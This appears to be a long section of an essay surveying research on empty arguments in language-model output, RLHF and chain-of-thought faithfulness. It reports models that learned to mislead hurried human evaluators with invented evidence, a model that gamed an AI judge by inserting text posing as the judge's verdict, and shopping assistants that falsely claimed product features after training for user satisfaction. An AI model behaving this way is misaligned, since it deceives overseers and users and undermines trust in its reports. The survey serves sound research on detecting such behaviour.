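F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference list has one conclusion and a model outputs four, including that one. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is only 0.4.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. When Kierans and colleagues read one model's chains of thought, they found more mundane causes for the low scores than being bad at the task. Models often listed three to six conclusions where the reference had one. They also split compound claims into two correct halves, and the judge could give both halves zero because it was looking for a single match.

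Changing the instructions raised scores substantially in a newer group of five models. Claude Opus 4.5's score for finding premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66 when the prompt gave the number of premises. With the format and framing that suited each model best, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Choosing the best condition afterwards inflates these scores, but the average still rose from 0.51 to 0.58 when all five models used one fixed format. Kierans and colleagues attribute the low original scores in large part to output format and task framing rather than to an inability to reconstruct arguments.

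In the same study, removing the source passage barely hurt the models' performance at finding a conclusion, and often improved it. The arguments are well known, and the models could apparently reconstruct them from memory. This would be a serious problem in a test for emptiness, because a model could read an empty paragraph on a famous topic and fill in the missing argument.

The study is preliminary because it covers only three articles, one person checked the reference arguments, and it has no human score for comparison. These limitations don't affect the lesson about format.

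### Asking the critical questions

*Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) catalogues about 60 common patterns of argument. Each comes with *critical questions* about where the pattern tends to fail. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who says sunscreen is unnecessary today because Dr. Smith says nobody needs it in May. This is an argument from expert opinion, so a critic should ask whether Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care and whether other experts agree. If the speaker instead argues that sunscreen is unnecessary today because yesterday went fine without it, the critic should ask whether today's weather is similar.

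To use the questions as a measure, an evaluator identifies the pattern, selects the questions that apply and checks which ones the text answers. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI agents' decisions, divides the number of questions answered by the number that apply, so a text that answers one of four gets 0.25. The list of unanswered questions is often more useful than the score because each question identifies a specific gap.

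The main error is to mistake an incomplete argument for an empty one. "Take an umbrella, because the forecast is for heavy rain" leaves out who made the forecast and how reliable it is, so its coverage is low, but the reason is still good. A long text can also get a high coverage score by answering every question badly, unless someone grades the answers too.

The critical questions themselves have to be good. Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from debates and online discussions, with nearly 5,000 critical questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question *useful* if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, *unhelpful* if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and *invalid* if it had one of five faults, such as being so general that it would fit any text. They labelled 61% of the questions useful.

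Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of the 34 passages in the test set. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an average of 57% of its questions rated useful. That is probably a slight underestimate, since the automatic scoring counted any question it couldn't match to a labelled one as not useful. Many of Claude's questions followed the same template, asking what evidence supported a given claim. Such a question can have the form of criticism without much thought behind it, although Claude was fairly good at choosing which claims to ask about.

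These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Automatic labelling may be harder to improve. When models labelled the questions directly, their agreement with people never exceeded 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.57 when a model only had to match new questions to ones people had already labelled.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) used critical questions to test nine models on 200 moral dilemmas. After a model gave its verdict and reasons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the pattern of argument and adapted the critical questions to the case. The model answered them, then Claude and GPT-5.4 scored its defence on versions of the three textbook tests: acceptability, relevance and sufficiency.

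Fewer than 0.5% of each model's defences failed on relevance. About 18% failed on at least one criterion, nearly always sufficiency. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the models sometimes give weak arguments but almost never empty ones.

I would not read it that way, because the judges scored what a model wrote after questioning.

When questioned, a capable model can supply a reason that its original text lacked. A chatbot that first defended Sunday opening as "forward-looking" and mentioned residents' working hours only when questioned could pass, even though its first justification was empty. In addition, both judges were language models, like the one that overrated the legal exam judgments.

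The scores may also discourage honest concessions. Low-scoring defences contained more words such as "might" and "could". Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 55% of the time, mainly because its answers, taken together, didn't adequately settle the questions. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring records when a model narrows its claim, but not whether the narrowing was justified.

### Editing the text

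A researcher can also keep the conclusion, delete the reasons or replace them with reasons from another topic, and ask readers to rate the text again. The measure is the change in the rating, which depends on the reader as well as the text. If the rating stays the same, either the original reasons gave no support or the reader didn't notice they were gone.

Measuring what changes when the reasoning is deleted from a text can mislead about why the change occurred. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could change one another's answers. The persuading model succeeded 46.3% of the time when it sent its message without its chain of thought, and 65.8% when it included the chain of thought. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the rate to 62.3%, which is 82% of that 19.5-point gain. Repeating a sentence with the conclusion worked better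 than the real reasoning, at 70.9%.

Content still had some effect. Substituting another model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%, below the rate with no reasoning at all. The researchers suggest that flawed or contradictory reasoning does harm.

A *two-by-two design* separates the effects by varying form and content independently. Here are four versions of the library argument, with invented ratings out of 10 from a single imaginary judge:

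| Version | Text | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|
| Form and content | "The library should open on Sundays for one clear reason: many residents work until after it closes on weekdays. Therefore, the case is strong." | 8.0 |
| Form only | "The library should open on Sundays for one clear reason: it would be a forward-looking step. Therefore, the case is strong." | 6.5 |
| Content only | "Open the library on Sundays. Many residents work until after it closes on weekdays." | 6.0 |
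| Neither | "Open the library on Sundays. It would be a forward-looking step." | 3.0 |

Adding content raises the rating by 1.5 when form is present (8.0 − 6.5) and by 3.0 when form is absent (6.0 − 3.0), for an average of 2.25. Adding form raises it by 2.0 when content is present (8.0 − 6.0) and by 3.5 when content is absent (6.5 − 3.0). That average is 2.75, so this judge rewards form more than content.

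A single before-and-after comparison would not show this. Someone who deleted the reason from the full version would see the rating fall from 8.0 to 6.5 and could correctly report that the judge notices reasons. But both texts have the form of an argument, so comparing them can't show how much the form adds to the rating. Someone who compared the full version with the last one would see a fall of 5.0 and might attribute all of it to the missing reason, although the form is missing too.

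The result applies only to these edits. A stronger reason or a clumsier layout could reverse the order, so a real experiment needs many topics and several versions of each edit.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. They kept the answers the same and changed the explanations. Generic text in the form of an explanation, but with no specific content, made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer. A plausible explanation specific to the question made them more likely to accept it, and their rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 42.4% to 29.7%.

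Form alone therefore didn't persuade these judges, unlike the padding in the persuasion experiment. Mistaken content misled them more than empty explanations did. The design has no version that gives the content without the form of an explanation, so it can't measure the average effects of content and form separately.

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To see whether they had become more discerning or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two formulas from signal detection theory. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *r* the share of right answers that it rejects. The function *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve:

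d′ = z(w) − z(r)

c = ½[z(w) + z(r)]

A higher *d′* means that the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower *c* means that it accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the average rejection rates, *d′* rises only slightly with explanations, from 0.54 to 0.61, while *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations mainly made the judges more lenient. In an experiment with only correct answers, this leniency would have looked like an improvement.

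Swapping in an explanation from another question had the opposite effect. All 14 judges became more inclined to reject, and their rejection rate for correct answers rose by 30.7 points. This is encouraging, but a judge can pass this test just by noticing that the subject has changed. It would be harder to catch an irrelevant reason on the right subject, such as the fact that the library has served the town since 1911.

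The main problem with editing tests is that an edit usually changes more than the researcher intended. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied models that reject an option because its profile lacks some fact, such as a date of death. The study compared the effect of adding that fact with that of adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Adding the fact changed the models' choices more, with an odds ratio of 3.57, but the uncertainty interval was wide, from 1.54 to 8.26. The two sentences also differed in fluency, and controlling for that weakened one of the study's effects. The experiment tests faithfulness rather than support, but a test of support needs the same kind of control.

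Researchers can edit form in a similar way. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used language models to make arguments more or less emotional while keeping their meaning. Edits can also test an automatic measure. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) swapped reasons between unrelated samples to check that its scores would fall. Any proposed measure of support should at least give lower scores after such a swap.

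### Counting features

Software can also measure properties of a text, such as its length, its sentence structure or the number of sentences that state a premise. Because the results are numbers, this is the easiest way to compare thousands of texts. The main limitation is that these measurements describe the parts of an argument but don't show whether they support one another.

*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) applies 57 metrics to argumentative texts, most of them student essays, before and after language models tried to improve them. The metrics cover word choice, sentence structure, meaning and rhetorical effect. The models usually shortened the texts, used longer words and merged sentences. Language models' scores for persuasiveness and coherence rose almost everywhere.

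The number of premise sentences fell. In essays rewritten by Llama 3.1, the average drop ranged from 2.5 to 8.9 per text. This doesn't show that any reasons had disappeared, because the software labelled whole sentences and would count two premises merged into one sentence as one. Its labels were also 77% accurate, so some of them were wrong.

Reading the texts revealed a problem the metrics had missed. One essay claimed, without much explanation, that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs. Llama neither explained the claim nor removed it. Huber and Niklaus concluded that the model didn't appear to check the logical quality of arguments.

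More sophisticated software compares meanings, but it has a similar weakness. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks that test five skills: finding arguments in a text, identifying their perspectives, judging their quality, reasoning about them and generating new ones. GPT-4.1 did best of 11 models, with an average score of 0.633. Its lowest score across the five skills was 0.477, for judging quality. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

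The scores for generating arguments came from BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's text with that of a reference text. Every model scored between 0.79 and 0.87, including one with just 4 billion parameters. But when three people rated counterarguments from four of the models, the best model's replies averaged only 2.67 out of 5 for relevance, despite a BERTScore of 0.825. An empty rebuttal can resemble a good one because it discusses the same subject in much the same words.

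### Why disagreement between raters limits every measure

All four methods depend on human judgement. People decide which premise is missing, which question is useful, how good an edited text is, or which sentences to label as premises when training the software. If people disagree about these decisions, there is no single right answer to check a measure against.

The usual statistic for agreement is Cohen's kappa:

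κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected by chance. Correcting for chance can change the conclusion. In Huber and Niklaus's study, two reviewers preferred the rewritten text 79% of the time on average, and agreed with each other on 65.8% of the texts. But if both had chosen the rewrite at random 79% of the time, they would have agreed on about 67% (0.79² + 0.21²). So they generally liked the rewrites, but they agreed on which texts had improved no more often than expected by chance.

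Agreement is higher elsewhere, but still limited. The fact-checkers who labelled critical questions reached a kappa of 0.54 after three rounds of work on their guidelines. In the moral-argument study, the AI judge's kappa with a human rater was about 0.52. Henselmans and colleagues' two AI judges agreed on 89.6% of their pass-or-fail decisions, which is a kappa of roughly 0.65 if each failed about 18% of defences. But AI judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

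Ratings of single arguments can be very noisy. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found two nearly equivalent arguments against capital punishment in a large crowd-rated dataset. One said capital punishment is against God's will, and the other said only God decides who lives and dies. Their quality scores were 0.42 and 1.0. If a measure correctly gave both arguments the same score, it would seem wrong about at least one when checked against these ratings.

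If two equally reliable raters' scores correlate at *r* and their errors are independent, even a perfect measure of what they are both trying to judge will correlate with either rater at only √r. When *r* is 0.5, that correlation is about 0.71.

Averaging more ratings reduces random error, but measuring a small effect takes many ratings. In the library example, the gap between the effects of form and content is half a point (2.75 − 2.25). If individual ratings of each version had a standard deviation of 1.5, it would take about 72 independent ratings per version for that gap to be twice its standard error. Extra raters would not correct a shared bias, such as a tendency to overrate tidy paragraphs.

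## How training on human approval can reward the form of an argument

A shared preference for tidy paragraphs does more harm in training than in evaluation, because a model trained on human ratings learns to write more of whatever the raters liked. Raters in RLHF usually just pick the answer they prefer, so they may choose an empty argument if it looks better than the alternative.

### Three rewards

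Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- *True correctness* is the verdict that experts with unlimited time would reach. Developers want models to maximise this, but they can't afford to collect it at scale.
- *Human ratings* come from individual people working against the clock. They miss subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
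- The *training reward* is an automatic score that imitates those ratings, usually from a reward model. It is the only one of the three that the training algorithm uses.

The training reward reflects the raters' weaknesses. If raters can't tell whether an answer is right but like the way it is argued, the reward model learns to score answers by how they are argued.

In an invented example, a chatbot answers hard questions. A fifth of its answers come with a polished argument and the rest are plain, but both kinds are right half the time. Hurried raters approve 70% of the polished answers and 50% of the plain ones, or 54% overall. A reward model fitted to their choices scores polished answers one point higher than plain ones.

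Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the next step with a standard idealisation of RLHF. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how hard training pushes, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a share *p* of the answers is polished and their reward is higher by *d*, the polished share after training is

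p′ = p·e^(βd) / (p·e^(βd) + 1 − p)

Here *p* is 0.2 and *d* is 1. The polished share doubles to 40% with β = 1 and reaches 65% with β = 2. In the second case, approval rises from 54% to 63% and the average reward also rises. A developer who saw only the ratings would think the chatbot had improved, but it is still right only half the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, the trait goes with a higher value of e^(βr). Because this weighting is exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many slightly low ones. RLHF can therefore make polished form more or less common, depending on whether the reward favours it. If the reward model scored polished answers a point lower, training at β = 2 would cut their share to about 3%.

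### A test with real raters

Wen and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether this happens with people. Their main task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers first trained the model, Meta's small Llama 2 7B, to imitate example arguments, then trained it with RLHF against one of two reward models. These were a task-specific one trained to imitate people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots.

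Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged model answers to 250 questions, some written before RLHF and some after. They had the passage each question was about, but only three minutes per question, far too little time to read it all. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one.

| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after |
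|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| General | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions. Overall approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 points with the general one, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators were less accurate than chance when judging answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model.

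In a second experiment, on programming problems, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, false approvals rose much less. On the reading task, this reward did not depend on the arguments, so they stayed unconvincing and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself, made the arguments more persuasive.

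The model invented evidence for its arguments both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, and the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently for its choice, and its fallacies were subtler. Most invented evidence makes an argument mistaken rather than empty, so the study measured how convincing wrong answers were, not how many arguments were empty.

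In one of its examples, though, the argument is close to empty. Asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do, the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. It cited an invented quotation about how many billions open access would add to the British and American economies. Even if those figures were real, they would hardly support the answer, because they have little to do with publishers' income. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

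### The missing stories

The experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was not given the story. It received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it had to score the argument without any way to check it.

The model in training saw very little of each story too, because the code cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

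They then fixed the setting that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They did not fix the task-specific setting, repeat the human study, or rerun the programming experiment, which had a milder version of the flaw because its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

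According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended withholding the story from the reward models as realistic, because human judges in an earlier study had also worked without the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the original paper's description of the design omits the restriction. The story is missing from an appendix table of the reward models' inputs, but few readers would notice that.

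The human results still hold for those particular models. People, who did have the stories, accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF. But the explanation has to be narrower than the paper's title suggests. Training on a reward that can score an argument but can't check its answer makes wrong answers more convincing. The experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the set-up inflated the size of the effect.

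In their own results, the repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong. Nobody tested whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before, which matters because a model can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more misleading.

The other gap concerns a follow-up run that kept the newer model but took the full stories away again. Accuracy barely rose above chance. The researchers report no reward hacking (gaming the reward instead of doing the task) in this run, but they define it as the reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes a rising reward with flat accuracy, as in the invented chatbot example.

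The flawed set-up may also resemble some real tasks more than it resembles reading comprehension. The conceptual questions described earlier have no answer key, and raters have little to go on except the argument. The parallel is only partial, because raters can at least examine the reasoning in a philosophical argument, whereas the reward model had no way to determine what happened in a story it wasn't given.

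### When the judge can see the whole problem

A more recent experiment avoids the missing-information objection, though it uses an AI judge instead of people. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by reading the problem and the solution and deciding whether the final answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of this training.

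Accuracy on new problems rose to about 73%, then fell as training went on, even though the judge's approval kept rising. Training on the right answers reached about 77%.

The model had found ways to win approval without solving the problem. It used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. It also inserted comments made to look like the judge's evaluation. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In a run with a deliberately weakened judge, one such comment was "The judge is convinced", an almost entirely empty justification that asserts the verdict instead of giving a reason for it.

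The judge also got worse, although the researchers never changed it. Its evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and it accepted unjustified claims. Asking the model to write its solutions in numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and performance then fell quickly.

The same pattern appears here with newer models and a judge that had the full problem. This doesn't show that the same tricks would fool human raters. A person would probably notice if a solution included a statement that it had succeeded, at least the first few times.

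### Satisfied users and indifference to truth

The closest attempt to count empty text before and after RLHF is by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*. They start from Frankfurt's idea of speech that is indifferent to the truth and divide it into several kinds. The main four are:

- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent and superficially persuasive text with no substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
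- *Paltering* means using true statements to mislead, such as citing a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk.
- *Weasel words* are vague expressions that avoid a firm statement, such as "studies suggest" or "may help".
- *Unverified claims* are confident assertions without evidence.

Empty rhetoric overlaps with empty argument but is broader, because flowery text needn't argue for anything.

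To calculate their Bullshit Index, a separate measure, the researchers ask the model whether a statement is true and treat the probability that it gives to "yes" as its belief. They then record whether its reply to a user asserted the statement or denied it. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserted, μ₀ is its average belief in those it denied, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it asserted. If the two averages are 0.55 and 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the model asserted half the statements, then *r* is (0.10 / 0.25) × 0.5 = 0.2, and the index is 0.8. In this example, the model is only slightly more likely to assert a statement it believes than one it doubts.

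An index near 0 means that a model's claims follow its beliefs closely, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because the formula ignores the sign of *r*. The index also doesn't measure the reasons a model gives, so it can't identify an empty argument. For example, a model might sincerely believe that the library should open on Sundays but defend the plan only by calling it forward-looking.

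In the main experiment, the model acted as a shopping assistant and had information about three products that was hidden from the customer. The customer asked for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the model's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or showed neither. They compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

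When the information didn't show whether the product had the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 22.3% to 79.1%. Even when the information showed that the feature was missing, Llama 3 8B's rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating also rose, to more than 80%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, which suggests that the model still tracked the facts but reported them less consistently.

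The study also has an example that is closer to an empty argument than these unsupported or false claims are. A customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the model's information didn't specify the screen type of two of the three sets. Before RLHF, the model said so. Afterwards, it said that those two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which sounds like a reason to buy one but doesn't tell the customer whether either has an OLED screen.

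An AI judge found 39.8% more empty rhetoric after RLHF in the shopping conversations, and about 9.4% more across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. These figures are much less certain than those for unsupported claims, because people barely agree on what counts as empty rhetoric. Liang and colleagues had ten people assess each of 30 responses for each category, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

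The AI judge matched the majority's verdict on empty rhetoric 70% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of the raters agreed. In a second study, people who first read the judge's reasoning agreed with it about empty rhetoric 96% of the time. This is weak support for the judge's accuracy because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, seeing its verdict probably influenced people's answers.

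Empty rhetoric also had no measurable bad effect on what users chose to buy, either before or after RLHF. Paltering did, and its estimated harm nearly doubled after RLHF. Empty rhetoric could plausibly be harmless here, because praise for a television gives a buyer no false information about it. But noisy labels would also make a real effect harder to detect.

The RLHF results come from two small, old models in a setting with an obvious incentive to please the customer. The paper also doesn't specify whether people or another model supplied the training ratings, so it is clearer evidence of what training for satisfaction can do than of what training on human approval does.

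### What raters and reward models prefer

This mechanism can produce empty arguments only if raters sometimes prefer them and reward models learn that preference. Citations provide an unusually clear test of whether raters prefer empty arguments, because a citation has the form of a justification and anyone can check whether the source supports the claim.

*Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between answers from AI systems that search the web. People tended to prefer answers with citations that supported their claims (coefficient 0.29), but the association was nearly as strong for irrelevant citations (0.27). This is perhaps the most direct evidence that human approval can reward an empty justification, although it is a correlation and the answers could have differed in other ways.

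Raters did better on the platform described in *SciArena* (2025), which is similar but covers questions about scientific literature. They clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, made by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset, PhD-level raters were less likely to favour answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Whether approval rewards form therefore depends on who gives it and what they can check.

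Reward models can also be biased against expressions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a major ranking. It used questions with known answers and began some responses with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at preferring it to a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

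A reward model with this bias penalises what Toulmin called the qualifier. If the bias extends to longer arguments, which Fein and colleagues didn't test, a writer who concedes a point and becomes less certain would get less reward than one who says "you're right" and repeats the claim just as confidently.

The reward models also tended to favor answers that agreed with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, they preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Bias toward length was less consistent. The oldest model rewarded padding, while several newer ones sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

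Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found a different weakness in small reward models that predict whether a mathematical solution is correct. Deleting the question changed their scores less than deleting half of the solution did. When one of them picked the best of 16 solutions, its average accuracy across four tests was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it.

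A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, so deleting the question may remove little information about what the solution is supposed to prove. The scores changed more when the researchers replaced the question with another or altered its numbers than when they deleted it. These reward models detected some contradictions between question and solution, but their scores depended mostly on whether the text was coherent.

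Shapira and colleagues tested, for sycophancy, whether these biases pass into the models that developers train, which Fein and colleagues did not do. For each question with a mistaken user, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the reward model gave agreement the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Nobody seems to have run the same test for empty arguments, but it would be simple to adapt by replacing the agreeing answers with empty justifications and the corrections with justifications that give a real reason.

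### Copying from people

A simpler explanation for empty arguments is that models learn them from human writing. People often write them in advertisements, press releases and student essays, and a model that learns to predict such text will learn to produce them too. The death-penalty argument discussed earlier, which uses "still" without weighing anything, is one example of what models can imitate.

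Copying probably explains much of the starting level. Wen and colleagues' model was already inventing evidence before RLHF, and Liang and colleagues' models were already making unsupported claims about a fifth of the time. Prompts can also bring out the habit without further training. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that it served both a user and an institution with interests of its own, its empty rhetoric rose by 16.0%. Asking the model to reason before answering raised its empty rhetoric by 20.9%. A model in a salesperson's role may simply be imitating how salespeople write.

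But copying doesn't easily explain why the same model changes when developers train it on approval. It also probably isn't the source of Gemini's comments in the judge's voice. Such comments can't be common in human mathematics, yet they spread to nearly every answer as training went on.

The two explanations are compatible. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training can amplify a trait only if the model already shows it, however strongly the reward favours that trait. Models first learn empty arguments from human writing, and training on approval can then make them more common. How much each contributes is unknown, because the before-and-after studies counted false approvals, unsupported claims and a loosely defined kind of rhetoric rather than empty arguments.

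## Written reasoning that does not produce the answer

Models write essays, chat replies and critiques for a reader. A chain of thought can also help the model itself, which sometimes can't get the answer right without it. In the tennis-ball example, the model may be working out the sum as it writes, or it may have had the answer before it started writing.

### Three questions about a chain of thought

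Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, a paper about training models out of unnecessary reasoning, distinguish three questions:

- The *logical* question is whether the written premises entail the answer.
- The *causal* question is whether the written steps caused the computation behind the answer.
- The *temporal* question is whether the model keeps writing after its answer is settled.

Only the logical question concerns the quality of the argument. Entailment is the standard for mathematics, while everyday arguments need only meet the weaker tests of relevance and sufficiency. A valid proof that ends with a long restatement passes the logical test but fails the temporal one, and a short invalid proof can pass the temporal test while failing the logical one.

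Researchers can test whether each step in a chain of reasoning follows logically from the earlier ones without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. *C2-Faith* (2026) starts with solutions in which human raters approved every step, replaces one step near the middle with a plausible rewrite that doesn't follow, and asks AI judges to find the fault.

Researchers usually approach the temporal question through *forced answering*. They cut the chain after each step, tell the model to stop and answer, and note when the eventual answer first appears. If a chain has *T* steps and the forced answer is first correct after step *c*, Parekh and Goyal calculate the share of post-commitment reasoning as

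(T − c) / (T − 1)

A ten-step chain whose answer is available after step four has a share of 6/9, or 67%. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) investigates the extreme case, in which the model has fixed its answer before the chain begins.

A model can write a correct reasoning step without using it to reach its answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to find the side of the regular octagon left by cutting the corners off a ten-inch square. The model calculated 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142 inches, and gave 4.14. Then it wrote "Wait", redid the subtraction with more decimal places and got 4.14 again. The second calculation is correct and supports the answer, but changing the numbers in it made almost no difference to the model's confidence in its answer.

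A written step can also determine what the model writes next without giving any reason for the answer, as a line such as "So the answer is 12" can. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue 50 times from each point in its chain of reasoning, to measure how much each step changed its chance of ending on its original answer. When a small Qwen model answered wrongly, the kind of step most likely to make a large difference was the statement of the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often produces a wrong answer at the very end instead of building towards it.

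Even a step that logic requires may have no measured effect. Suppose a model has to evaluate a long true-or-false expression, and the answer depends on one part that the model would work out correctly on every attempt. Writing that part down on this attempt doesn't raise the model's chance of success, because the model would have worked it out anyway.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues address the causal question one sentence at a time with their True-Thinking Score. To score a sentence, they cut the chain immediately after it, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gave after its full chain. Then they change the numbers in the sentence by 1, 2 or 3 and record the probability again. If the sentence contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

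The researchers repeat this comparison after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps, because those steps may already contain the same information. The first comparison tests whether the model needs the step when the rest of its work is intact, and the second tests whether the step can lead the model to *y* when the earlier steps are unreliable.

E₁ = P(y | context, step) − P(y | context, altered step)

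E₀ = P(y | altered context, step) − P(y | altered context, altered step)

Score = ½(|E₁| + |E₀|)

Here are three steps with invented probabilities:

| Step | Context intact: original step, altered step | Context altered: original step, altered step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.30, 0.30 | ½(0.01 + 0.00) = 0.005 |
| Used | 0.97, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.20 | ½(0.42 + 0.42) = 0.42 |
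| Redundant but usable | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.62, 0.20 | ½(0.01 + 0.42) = 0.215 |

The third step shows why the second comparison is needed. The model doesn't need this step while the rest of its work is intact, but would rely on it if that work were wrong.

The absolute value makes every effect positive, so a misleading step that almost turns the model away from *y* can score as high as one that leads to it. The score measures how much the model uses a step, regardless of the step's quality.

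Zhao and colleagues count steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. In their 2026 results on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, and they were mixed in with steps that the model did use. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4% of a small Qwen model's steps scored above 0.3.

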